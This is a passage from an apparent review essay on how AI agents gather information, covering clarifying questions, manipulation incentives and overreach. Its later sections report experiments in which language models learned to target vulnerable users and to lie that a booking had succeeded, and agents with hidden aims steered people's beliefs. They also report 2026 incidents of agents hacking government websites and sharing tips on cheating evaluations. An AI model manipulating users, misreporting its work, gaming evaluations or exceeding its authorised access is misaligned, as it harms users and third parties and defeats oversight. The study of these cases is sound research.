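They also built a variant, REIGN, that replaces the quality of the answer with information gain about the intent. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise measures a question by how far it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, on the grounds that models otherwise tend to ask safe, generic questions. These are the results for REVOIR and REIGN with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, at the smallest and largest word budgets:

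| Method and word budgets (agent/user) | Questions when the answer is final | Score | Questions + corrections when the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, 100/50 | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 400/200 | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, 100/50 | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, 400/200 | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 + 1.67 | 0.556 |

REIGN asked more questions for similar scores because it counts a sharper belief as a gain even when the answer stays the same. When the user could correct mistakes, REVOIR's total number of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven budgets tested, while REIGN's rose at all seven. REVOIR thus behaved as an agent should in the two-intent example when corrections take little effort.

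The differences in accuracy are small. A model that answered without asking any questions scored 0.495, and one that paraphrased the reference answer scored 0.619. An agent using ReAct, a common prompt that alternates reasoning with actions, scored 0.541 when its answer was final. It asked 3.8 questions and used at most a quarter as many tokens as REVOIR. REVOIR's advantage was clearer with two larger models, where it was more accurate than every version of ReAct.

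One of those models, GPT-5.4-mini, has an adjustable reasoning effort. Raising it above the "low" setting made the ReAct agents ask very few questions, and their accuracy improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the models spend the extra effort composing an answer rather than considering whether they have understood the question.

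Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided asking in another way, by covering several intents in one answer. Given the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions. It benefited from a judge that didn't penalise length, but covering several intents can still be sensible. In the two-intent example, if a combined action is worth 9 whichever intent is right, a question is worth at most 1, even if the action is final. Covering both intents is much harder when the task is booking a plane ticket than when it is listing actors.

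In the second test, ADAPT, an agent prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for somebody with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while most of its competitors could also ask while cooking.

| Method | Preferences satisfied, seen people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions |
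|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more of the preferences than the fine-tuned model while asking about a fifth as many questions. Its best version had the preference profiles of the "seen" people in its prompt as examples, so for those people it only had to work out which profile applied. The 56.0% for new people is therefore the fairer figure. Even without examples, REVOIR did better than the fine-tuned model and about as well as an agent that asked eleven times as many questions.

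Much of this success depended on how the agent stored its belief. The versions in the table kept a separate probability for each preference. Versions that kept a list of complete profiles used the same rule for deciding when to ask, but applied it to a poorer belief. Without examples, they satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct.

### Pricing mistakes and the user's time

The simpler rule of asking until the agent is confident enough ignores the stakes. If the right action in the two-intent example earned 1 instead of 10, the question would be worth 0.4 instead of 4, even though the agent would be just as confident.

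Dong and colleagues tested the difference with a version of Twenty Questions. In the low-stakes game, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the high-stakes game, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases from a real patient's conversation with a doctor, for a reward of 10. The language model gave a probability for each possibility and predicted the replies to a set of yes-or-no questions. The agent asked the question with the highest value of information, and stopped when no question's value exceeded a fixed penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after a confidence rule would have stopped it.

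Across these games, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Dong and colleagues also varied the cost of a question in the combined guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
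| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The alternatives had an advantage, since the researchers chose the best of nine settings for each cost, while the value-of-information agent needed no tuning. Even so, the agent should not have done worse in the last row, where the best alternative was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate estimates would do at least that well on average, because it would ask only when it expected to gain more than the question cost. This agent must have overvalued some of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes mattered most.

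Errors in estimating the harm from a mistake or the burden of a question matter as much as errors about intent. Suppose the agent in the two-intent example estimates the harm from a mistake at 1 when it is really 10. It values the question at 0.4, which is less than the burden of 1 from asking, so it doesn't ask and leaves the user 3 worse off on average than if it had asked. If it instead estimates the burden of interrupting the user at 1 when it is really 6, it asks a question worth 4 and leaves the user 2 worse off.

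None of these experiments measured the burden a question places on a person. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question, regardless of its length or how many had come before it. REVOIR's designers chose the word budgets in the factual test and set the penalty for a question in ADAPT at a negligible 0.0005. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that modelling mental effort is an open problem. They add that users should always be able to decline a question, and that some questions ask for sensitive information.

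### Whether the agent can use the answer

An agent benefits from asking a question only if it can use the answer. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* used the game *Collaborative Battleship* to separate the skill of asking questions from the skill of using the answers. It gave language models up to 15 yes-or-no questions and 40 shots per game, on the same 18 boards its human players had used.

To improve the questions, they had a model propose up to ten, turn each into a short program and run it on many sampled boards that fitted the evidence so far. The agent then picked the question with the highest information gain. To improve the shots, it fired at the square most likely to hold a ship across the sampled boards. To decide between asking and firing, it looked one step ahead and asked if

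0.95 × chance of a hit after the answer > chance of a hit now

If the best shot now had a 50% chance of a hit and a question would raise this to 60%, the agent would ask, because 0.95 × 60% is 57%, which is more than 50%. If the question would raise it only to 52%, the agent would fire, because 0.95 × 52% is 49.4%.

With all three changes, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against human players rose from 8% to 82%. It also beat GPT-5, a much stronger model, in 67% of comparisons at about 1% of the cost. Both results come from comparing separate games on the same boards, not from head-to-head play. The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding ships without wasting shots. Better questions alone raised it by less than 0.03 for both of the weaker models, while all three changes together raised Llama-4-Scout's score from 0.37 to 0.76.

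GPT-5 and the human players used about eight of their 15 questions, while the weaker models used nearly all of theirs. But human pairs that asked more questions tended to score higher. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a player seeks information.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure what an answer is worth to a particular agent. They start from one point in a simulated conversation, with the user's hidden goal held fixed. The agent continues several times on its own and several times after first asking a chosen question. The difference in average score is an estimate of the *residual query value*:

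g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here h is the conversation so far and z is what the question is about. Q is the expected score after asking, and V is the expected score if the agent carries on as it otherwise would. Carrying on can include asking questions, so the value of a question excludes anything the agent would have found out anyway. The value can be negative even when asking carries no penalty, because Good's guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that misuses the answer.

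Their example is a choice between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. If the user is equally likely to prefer any of eight airlines, asking which one they prefer yields three bits but doesn't help choose between the flights, just as the display doesn't help in the two-box problem. Asking whether the user has to arrive by noon yields at most one bit, but the answer can determine which flight to book.

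CLEAT trains a small controller to predict the residual query value of each question. The controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The paired outcomes used to train the controller also train the agent to use the answers. The value of a question changes as the agent improves, so CLEAT keeps measuring it. When the researchers stopped updating the controller after the start of training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

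With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On a travel-planning task, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. On a test of whether an agent recognises that a request lacks necessary details, it scored 84.0%, compared with 77.5%. An adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method, with a tuned threshold, scored 49.2% and 71.9% on these tasks. In some other settings, CLEAT's lead was smaller than the variation between runs. For phone-company support, for example, it scored 24.9% and the next best method scored 24.2%.

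Huang and colleagues also used information gain to choose which questions the agent practised during training. Compared with unguided practice, this improved performance in four of six settings and worsened it in the other two. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. Predicted residual query value did better than information gain in all six settings.

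CLEAT can choose only from a fixed list of things to ask about. Its training also requires replaying the same moment with the same user many times, which is possible only in a simulation.

### Looking beyond the next answer

REVOIR, the Battleship agent and Dong and colleagues' method all look only one answer ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only together, like the two slips of paper that revealed the prize's location. Planning to the end of a conversation would avoid this but is seldom practical.

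Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, avoid planning by rewarding a model for how a whole conversation turns out. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model questioned a simulated user who had the full description and then wrote its own. Its reward was

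recovered utility = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

Since the reward comes at the end, a question can earn credit for making a later question useful.

When the model asked one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so training had improved the model's asking rather than its guessing. When trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they usually asked fewer, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on average. This is unsurprising, because they had trained with a fixed number of questions and had never practised stopping.

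### Questions to real people

Researchers can run thousands of conversations with simulated users, but these may react differently from people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked volunteers whether the final answers in logged conversations would have satisfied them. The volunteers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. However, they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, so real users might correct an agent less often than simulated ones. REVOIR also did well when the simulated user sometimes gave unhelpful replies such as "just go with your best guess", but nobody has tested REVOIR in live conversations with people.

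Pranav M R and colleagues tested their trained model with people. In 456 sessions, 76 participants tried to recreate photographs by writing a request and then answering up to 15 questions from the model, stopping whenever they liked. The trained model produced images closer to the photographs than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. Because the participants decided when to stop, the experiment tested how well the model chose its questions, but not whether it could judge when to ask.

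Questions can also change how carefully people check the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, all prepared in advance, and two of them each broke one stated requirement. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that users could install themselves, as they had asked, but that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it within one.

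People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing each recommendation, 55 seconds on average compared with 81, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. Some of the extra acceptance may have been justified, because their recommendations matched the preferences they had just stated. But among the people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when its fault concerned a topic they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another topic. Matching preferences can't easily explain that difference, because both kinds of recommendation matched equally well.

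These results complicate the case for relying on corrections, because users can correct only the mistakes they notice. In the two-intent example, if users overlooked 39% of wrong results, the average payoff from acting at once would be 8.2 instead of 9.6. Asking would then be worthwhile if the question itself lowered the payoff by less than 1.8, instead of less than 0.4. But asking may also make users less careful about the rest of the result. Suppose one result in five contains an unrelated fault, and overlooking it lowers the payoff by 9. If asking raises the share of faults that users overlook from 39% to 52%, it lowers the average payoff by another 0.23. This loss would not have shown up with the simulated users in these experiments.

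## How learning about people can serve manipulation

An agent in an assistance game has no reason to steer the person it helps, because the two share a goal. Many everyday systems have their own goals, such as clicks, sales or approval. Learning about users helps these systems serve them better but can also help the systems change them. Manipulation here means covertly steering a person's beliefs, feelings or choices toward an aim the person has not accepted.

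### When changing the user pays

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. Its designers want it to find posts that suit each user, without changing the user to suit the posts. A user's opinions affect what they click on, so the system benefits from modeling those opinions. But the posts also influence the user's opinions, which affects later clicks. A more emotional user may be easier to predict, for example, so the system might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

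Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, ask what such a system has reason to observe and what it has reason to control. The graphical test for the value of information answers the first question. Listing every variable the agent would gain from setting is too broad an answer to the second, because it includes variables the agent cannot influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring this about. Similarly, the recommender would gain from setting the opinions that users start with, but its posts come too late to affect them.

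An instrumental control incentive exists only where the agent can influence a variable and its utility depends on that influence. Formally, there is one on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the agent's utility and X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. U(X_d) is the utility when X takes that value and everything else goes on as it does under the optimal policy. The formula therefore isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through X.

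In a causal influence diagram, an incentive to influence X is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. One such chain runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. As with the value of information, the graph doesn't show how strong the incentive is. The definition also excludes side effects, so a system can change people's opinions without having an incentive to.

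### What it is worth to know who is persuadable

Suppose the recommender shows a user one post in each of ten rounds. Posts that match the user's current views don't change those views, and the user clicks on 60% of them, so showing only matching posts earns 6 clicks on average. The recommender can instead show posts from a more extreme viewpoint, which the user clicks on only 40% of the time at first. After three rounds, a persuadable user adopts the new viewpoint and clicks on 90% of these posts, for an average total of 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5 clicks. Any other user keeps their views and the recommender goes back to matching posts, for an average total of 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.4 clicks.

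When the user is persuadable, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's views. Its best plan is to show ten extreme posts, which get 7.5 clicks. The same ten posts would get only 4 clicks if the user's views were what they would have been after seeing fitting posts.

Now suppose the system cannot tell whether a user is persuadable, and the odds are even. Trying to shift the user's views gets 6.45 clicks on average, compared with 6 from fitting posts, so the system tries it on everyone. If it knew who was persuadable, it would try only with them and average 6.75 clicks, so the knowledge adds 0.3 clicks per user. But if the system is unable to shift views, or a rule forbids it from trying, it shows everyone fitting posts whatever it knows, and the knowledge adds nothing.

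The share of persuadable users determines what the knowledge does to everyone else:

| Persuadable users | Clicks without knowing who they are | Clicks with knowing | Value of knowing | Whose views the system tries to shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.45 | 6.75 | 0.30 | Everyone without the knowledge, half with it |
| 20% | 6.00 | 6.30 | 0.30 | Nobody without it, one in five with it |
| 2% | 6.00 | 6.03 | 0.03 | Nobody without it, one in fifty with it |

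If half of the users are persuadable, an agent that knows which ones they are can avoid pointless attempts to manipulate the rest. This knowledge is what makes manipulation worthwhile when persuadable users are rare. The gain per user in the last row is tiny, but across 100 million users it adds up to 3 million clicks every ten rounds.

The system might also test whether users are persuadable. If a single extreme post revealed this, testing everyone would earn an average of 6.65 clicks when half of users were persuadable and 6.14 when one in five were, both more than the system could earn without testing. When 2% were persuadable, testing everyone would earn only 5.83, so the system would need a way to identify persuadable users that lost fewer clicks.

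### A model that learned whom to target

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Nobody instructed the model to manipulate anyone. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. A small group of these users, whom the researchers called "gameable", rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model learned to pick out the gameable users.

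Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It told them apart using descriptions in its prompt. Some descriptions implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but the model still learned to target gameable users when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. The researchers supplied this personal information, and the model learned how to use it during training.

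Ordinary tests missed the harm because it affected so few users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but it led to a different harm in a second setting, where the chatbot's booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to say that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of their trips.

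The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The largest model it tested had 27 billion parameters, conversations lasted one or two turns, and the researchers built the simulated users to reward harm. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show a further increase in harm. Williams and colleagues argue that the users need not be typical, since a few people who reward harmful answers are enough to produce the effect. They also cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on people's approval taught models to mislead the people who judged their answers.

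### Experiments with real people

Later experiments tested whether an agent with a hidden aim can change what real people choose and believe. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 participants. Each participant faced three imaginary decisions, either financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an agent for at least ten turns.

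All the agents ran on GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to benefit the user. A manipulative agent had a hidden aim, which was to get the user to prefer one particular harmful option. Another manipulative agent had the same kind of aim and also a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option or to the good one:

| Agent | Financial: to harmful | Financial: to good | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to good |
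|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different rates of harmful switching for two of the financial groups, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim. The difference between the groups is large in either set of figures. The list of tactics did not significantly change how often people switched. Most participants did not see the manipulative agents as a threat. In the financial decisions, 87% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden aim found it helpful, as did 97.5% of those who talked to the neutral agent.

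The researchers wrote the hidden aim into the agent's instructions. They promised the agent 100 points for the target option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one, and told it to consider the weaknesses associated with the user's personality. The agent without the list of tactics devised its own. The researchers gave every agent, including the neutral one, the participant's scores on a short personality questionnaire, so the trial measures the effect of a hidden aim but not how much the scores contributed to it.

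*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also varied the personal information. Its experiment, PUPPET, had 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the belief again. The agent had a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial one or none, and either had a profile of the participant or did not, which made six conditions. The profile came from a questionnaire on personality, moral values, income and life goals. At each turn, an agent with a hidden aim also received three randomly drawn tactics, such as guilt or false scarcity, and could use one or none.

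Participants' ratings moved by 15.8 points on average, counting movement in either direction and including people who talked to a neutral agent. A better measure of manipulation is the odds that a participant's belief moved in the harmful direction, which roughly doubled when the agent had a harmful hidden aim (an odds ratio of 2.01). A repeat with 115 people and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced almost the same average movement. Both groups gave their second rating right after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

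Shen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict how far a belief would move. Given the transcript and the participant's first rating, four models made predictions that correlated with the actual change at between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the profile, which came from a long questionnaire, raised one model's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 and left the other three almost unchanged. This result is relevant to the recommender, which can target persuadable users only if it can recognise them. But the models made their predictions after the conversation, so the test does not show whether a profile makes an agent more persuasive. Earlier studies that Shen and colleagues review are mixed on that question. Some found that tailoring a message to someone's psychology made it more persuasive, while one on political messages found little consistent gain over a good generic message.

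In both experiments with people, the researchers therefore set the hidden aims, though models can choose their tactics without instruction. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, cite studies in which models told only to be persuasive turned to flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. In the simulated therapy sessions, even the aim arose from training. But the researchers supplied the personal information in all three experiments, so none of them tests whether an agent would seek out a person's weaknesses. The recommender's 0.3 clicks give an agent a reason to do so, but whether trained agents act on such a reason remains to be tested.

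### Objectives that ignore gains from changing the user

As one remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer raises the reward, but finding posts the user would like still does. The predictions must reflect those original preferences. If the model learned from people who had already read a long series of the system's posts, its predictions would include the effects of those posts. The designers could avoid this by training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually.

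Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action:

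score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Here Z is the delicate part and Z_ā is how it would have developed under the default action ā. The agent gets credit for every effect of its action except those that pass through Z.

This objective, applied to the recommender with fitting posts as the default, treats every user's views as fixed. Starting with three extreme posts then scores at most 5.4 with any user, so the system always shows fitting posts and has no reason to learn who is persuadable. It still has reason to learn what users currently think, because that helps it find posts that fit.

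A small game shows how this differs from a ban. An agent is walking to an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts, and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent whose objective treats the person's position as fixed gains nothing by pushing the person in, so it goes the long way. But if it knocks the person in by accident, it will then take the short way and benefit from the harm.

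Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and they did not meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

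The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. They also describe a case where stability fails because the content a user finds most interesting happens to radicalise them. A system designed only to fit the user's tastes would then radicalise the user without having any incentive to change them.

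The designer also has to decide how the user's views would have developed by default. Over more than one step, experiments on real users generally cannot isolate the effect that passes through their views, so the designer needs a simulation or strong assumptions. An error in either could bring back a milder form of the problem. For example, if the designer wrongly assumed that users would drift toward extreme views on their own, the system would be rewarded for preparing extreme posts for them.

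### Withholding personal information

Another remedy is to keep the system from learning who is persuadable. In the invented case, this works well when persuadable people are rare, because a system that can't identify them leaves everyone alone. It fails when half of all users are persuadable, because the system then tries to influence everyone. Limits on personal data therefore protect a small vulnerable group better than they protect a population in which many people are easy to influence.

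An agent may also be able to manipulate a person without a profile of them. The agent in the experiment by Smith and colleagues had no profiles of its users, yet it shifted the beliefs of those who received no warning by an average of 15.3 points toward its hidden aim. Users also reveal a lot in conversation, and limits on what a company may collect beforehand do not cover this information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, notes that people disclose sensitive information to AI applications for convenience, often because they trust the applications as they would a person.

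Strict limits on data can also make manipulation harder to prove. To find out whether an agent exploited someone's loneliness, an investigator needs a record of what the person told it and how it replied, and that record is itself intimate. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability. They propose restricting who can open such records, revealing only the parts relevant to an incident, and setting different retention periods for routine data and evidence. These measures help people hold a company to account after the harm, but they do not change its system's incentive to cause it.

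### Telling people about the hidden aim

Disclosure tries to protect the user without changing the agent. Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that warns people during the conversation. After the agent's third reply, the interface shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labels replies that use a manipulative tactic, and the user can open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

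In a test of the interface, 488 people asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the agent's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Participants had chosen among topics on which they began with low belief and little confidence, so the 15.3-point shift may be larger than in ordinary conversations, but this selection applied to both groups.

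The warnings changed what people thought of the agent more than what they planned to do. They lowered ratings of how ethical the agent was by 0.85 standard deviations, and people's intention to act on its advice by 0.52. About 40% of the messages people sent with the interface showed no resistance, and fewer than one in twenty questioned the agent's motives.

These results come from unusually good warnings, because the interface took its labels from the agent's own plan, where the agent had stated its aim and the tactic it was about to use. A company that deploys a manipulative agent would be unlikely to supply that information. Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone and gave up. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled 100 replies, and a language model's labels barely agreed with theirs. In PUPPET's data, only one of nine scores from existing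 tools for detecting manipulation or persuasion correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was weak (0.14). A tool can recognise manipulative language and still miss the conversations that change people's minds most.

### Help that also changes minds

Helping people well also requires learning about them, and it often changes what they believe. A tutor must find out which mistake a pupil is making before correcting it, and a doctor who knows that a patient is afraid of needles can explain an injection differently. The agents that asked clarifying questions about breakfast or flights did better because they learned what people wanted. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the neutral agent had the same access to participants' personality scores as the manipulative ones, and after talking to it, participants switched to the good option in about three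 decisions out of ten. A rule against learning about users or influencing them would prevent this help along with the harm.

The objection is especially damaging to path-specific objectives that cover too much. If a tutoring system treated all of a pupil's beliefs as delicate, it would get no credit for anything the pupil learned, so it would have no reason to teach. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for cases where nobody can say, or should say, which state is better. Those cases include a voter's party loyalty but not a pupil's arithmetic. Many cases, such as a user's view of a vaccine, lie between the two, and somebody has to decide which beliefs the objective protects.

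An assistant can use the same information to help a user or to manipulate them. Suppose it learns that its user shops impulsively when lonely. If the user has asked for help with saving money, the assistant can suggest waiting a day before a purchase. If a shop has secretly told it to increase sales, it can use the same fact to time its offers. The difference is whether the user has accepted the aim. By this standard, even PUPPET's beneficial hidden aims are doubtful. An agent that secretly steers someone toward healthier habits may leave them better off, but Shen and colleagues point out that it can still be paternalistic, because it overrides a choice the person had thought about.

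Disclosure fits this distinction better than the other remedies because it lets people decide whether to accept the aim. But a warning might make them reject good advice. Smith and colleagues gave every participant a harmful agent, so their experiment cannot show how much honest advice people would ignore if a faulty detector gave it the same labels.

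## When the search for information exceeds the agent's authority

An agent can also do harm while gathering information even when it isn't trying to influence anyone. It may open files its user never meant it to read, or get past a website's restrictions to find a statistic. Overreach means seeking or taking information, access or means beyond what the task needs or the agent is permitted to use.

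### A cost the agent does not count

In the two-box problem, the 90% test is worth 3 because it raises the agent's expected winnings from 6 to 9. Suppose the testing device is in a neighbour's locked cabinet, and forcing the lock does 5 worth of damage. An agent whose goal includes only its own winnings takes the test and gains 3. The neighbour loses 5, so together they are 2 worse off. This happens because the agent leaves the neighbour's loss out of its calculation. It doesn't need to bear the neighbour any ill will or value knowledge for its own sake. If the agent counted that loss in full, the test would be worth −2, and the agent would open L without testing.

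Harm and authority are separate matters, though. If the lock cost only 1 to repair, the test would produce a net gain of 2, but the neighbour still wouldn't have agreed to it.

A penalty that deters an agent from breaking a rule while its permitted tools work may also stop deterring it when those tools fail. Suppose the agent may use the 90% test freely but incurs a penalty of 2 if it looks inside the boxes, which would always reveal the prize. After the test, looking would add only 1 on average, so the agent obeys the rule. If the test breaks down, looking would add 4, so the agent breaks the rule for a net gain of 2, even though neither its goal nor the penalty has changed.

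### Ordinary questions, unauthorised methods

Agents on the public internet behaved in much this way in 2026. Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, found some of the evidence in the public records of a web-security service. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were trying to look up ordinary data for tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When the normal ways of getting the data failed, the agents tried to break into the websites that held it.

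A week later the group reported more cases in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The table lists the attempts from both reports, along with a break-in that the Australian government announced:

| Target | Date (2026) | Link to OpenAI | Non-public data obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | Not established | None found |
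| Data USA, a provider of public statistics | 28 May | Transluce infers it | None found |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Not established | None found |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | A label in the requests points to it | None found |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June (Australian time) | OpenAI confirmed it | Yes |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Transluce infers it | None found |

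The two inferred links depend on a third incident. In May and June, a large group of agents took over a dormant German software wiki and posted to it roughly 17,000 times. Fortune (2026) reports that they used it to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. Cable and colleagues connect the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to this group because the targets, tactics and timing match. OpenAI's confirmation covers the group, but Transluce inferred the connection to those two attempts.

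The Department of Education case shows how ordinary the tasks could be. The agents made more than 200,000 requests, apparently to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, Google's benchmark for web research. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI, but anyone could have written such a label. In the Canadian case, the agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute that activity to OpenAI.

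No successful attempts were found, but the records cover only what passed through a few public services, so they could miss one made some other way. They also don't include the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI may not be the only company whose agents do this. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists reports that volunteers wrote in October. In one, models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs, though the volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded. In two others, the model and its operator are unknown.

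### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the only one in the table where an agent is known to have obtained non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

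Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI agent began with routine requests to the portal and broke in after the portal denied it access to certain information. The non-public material it accessed included aggregate health statistics, internal file names, and parts of the portal's program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the entry was unauthorised and called its impact "relatively minor".

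ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI said its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI discovered the activity in August, almost two months after the break-in, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a general mailbox for security tips.

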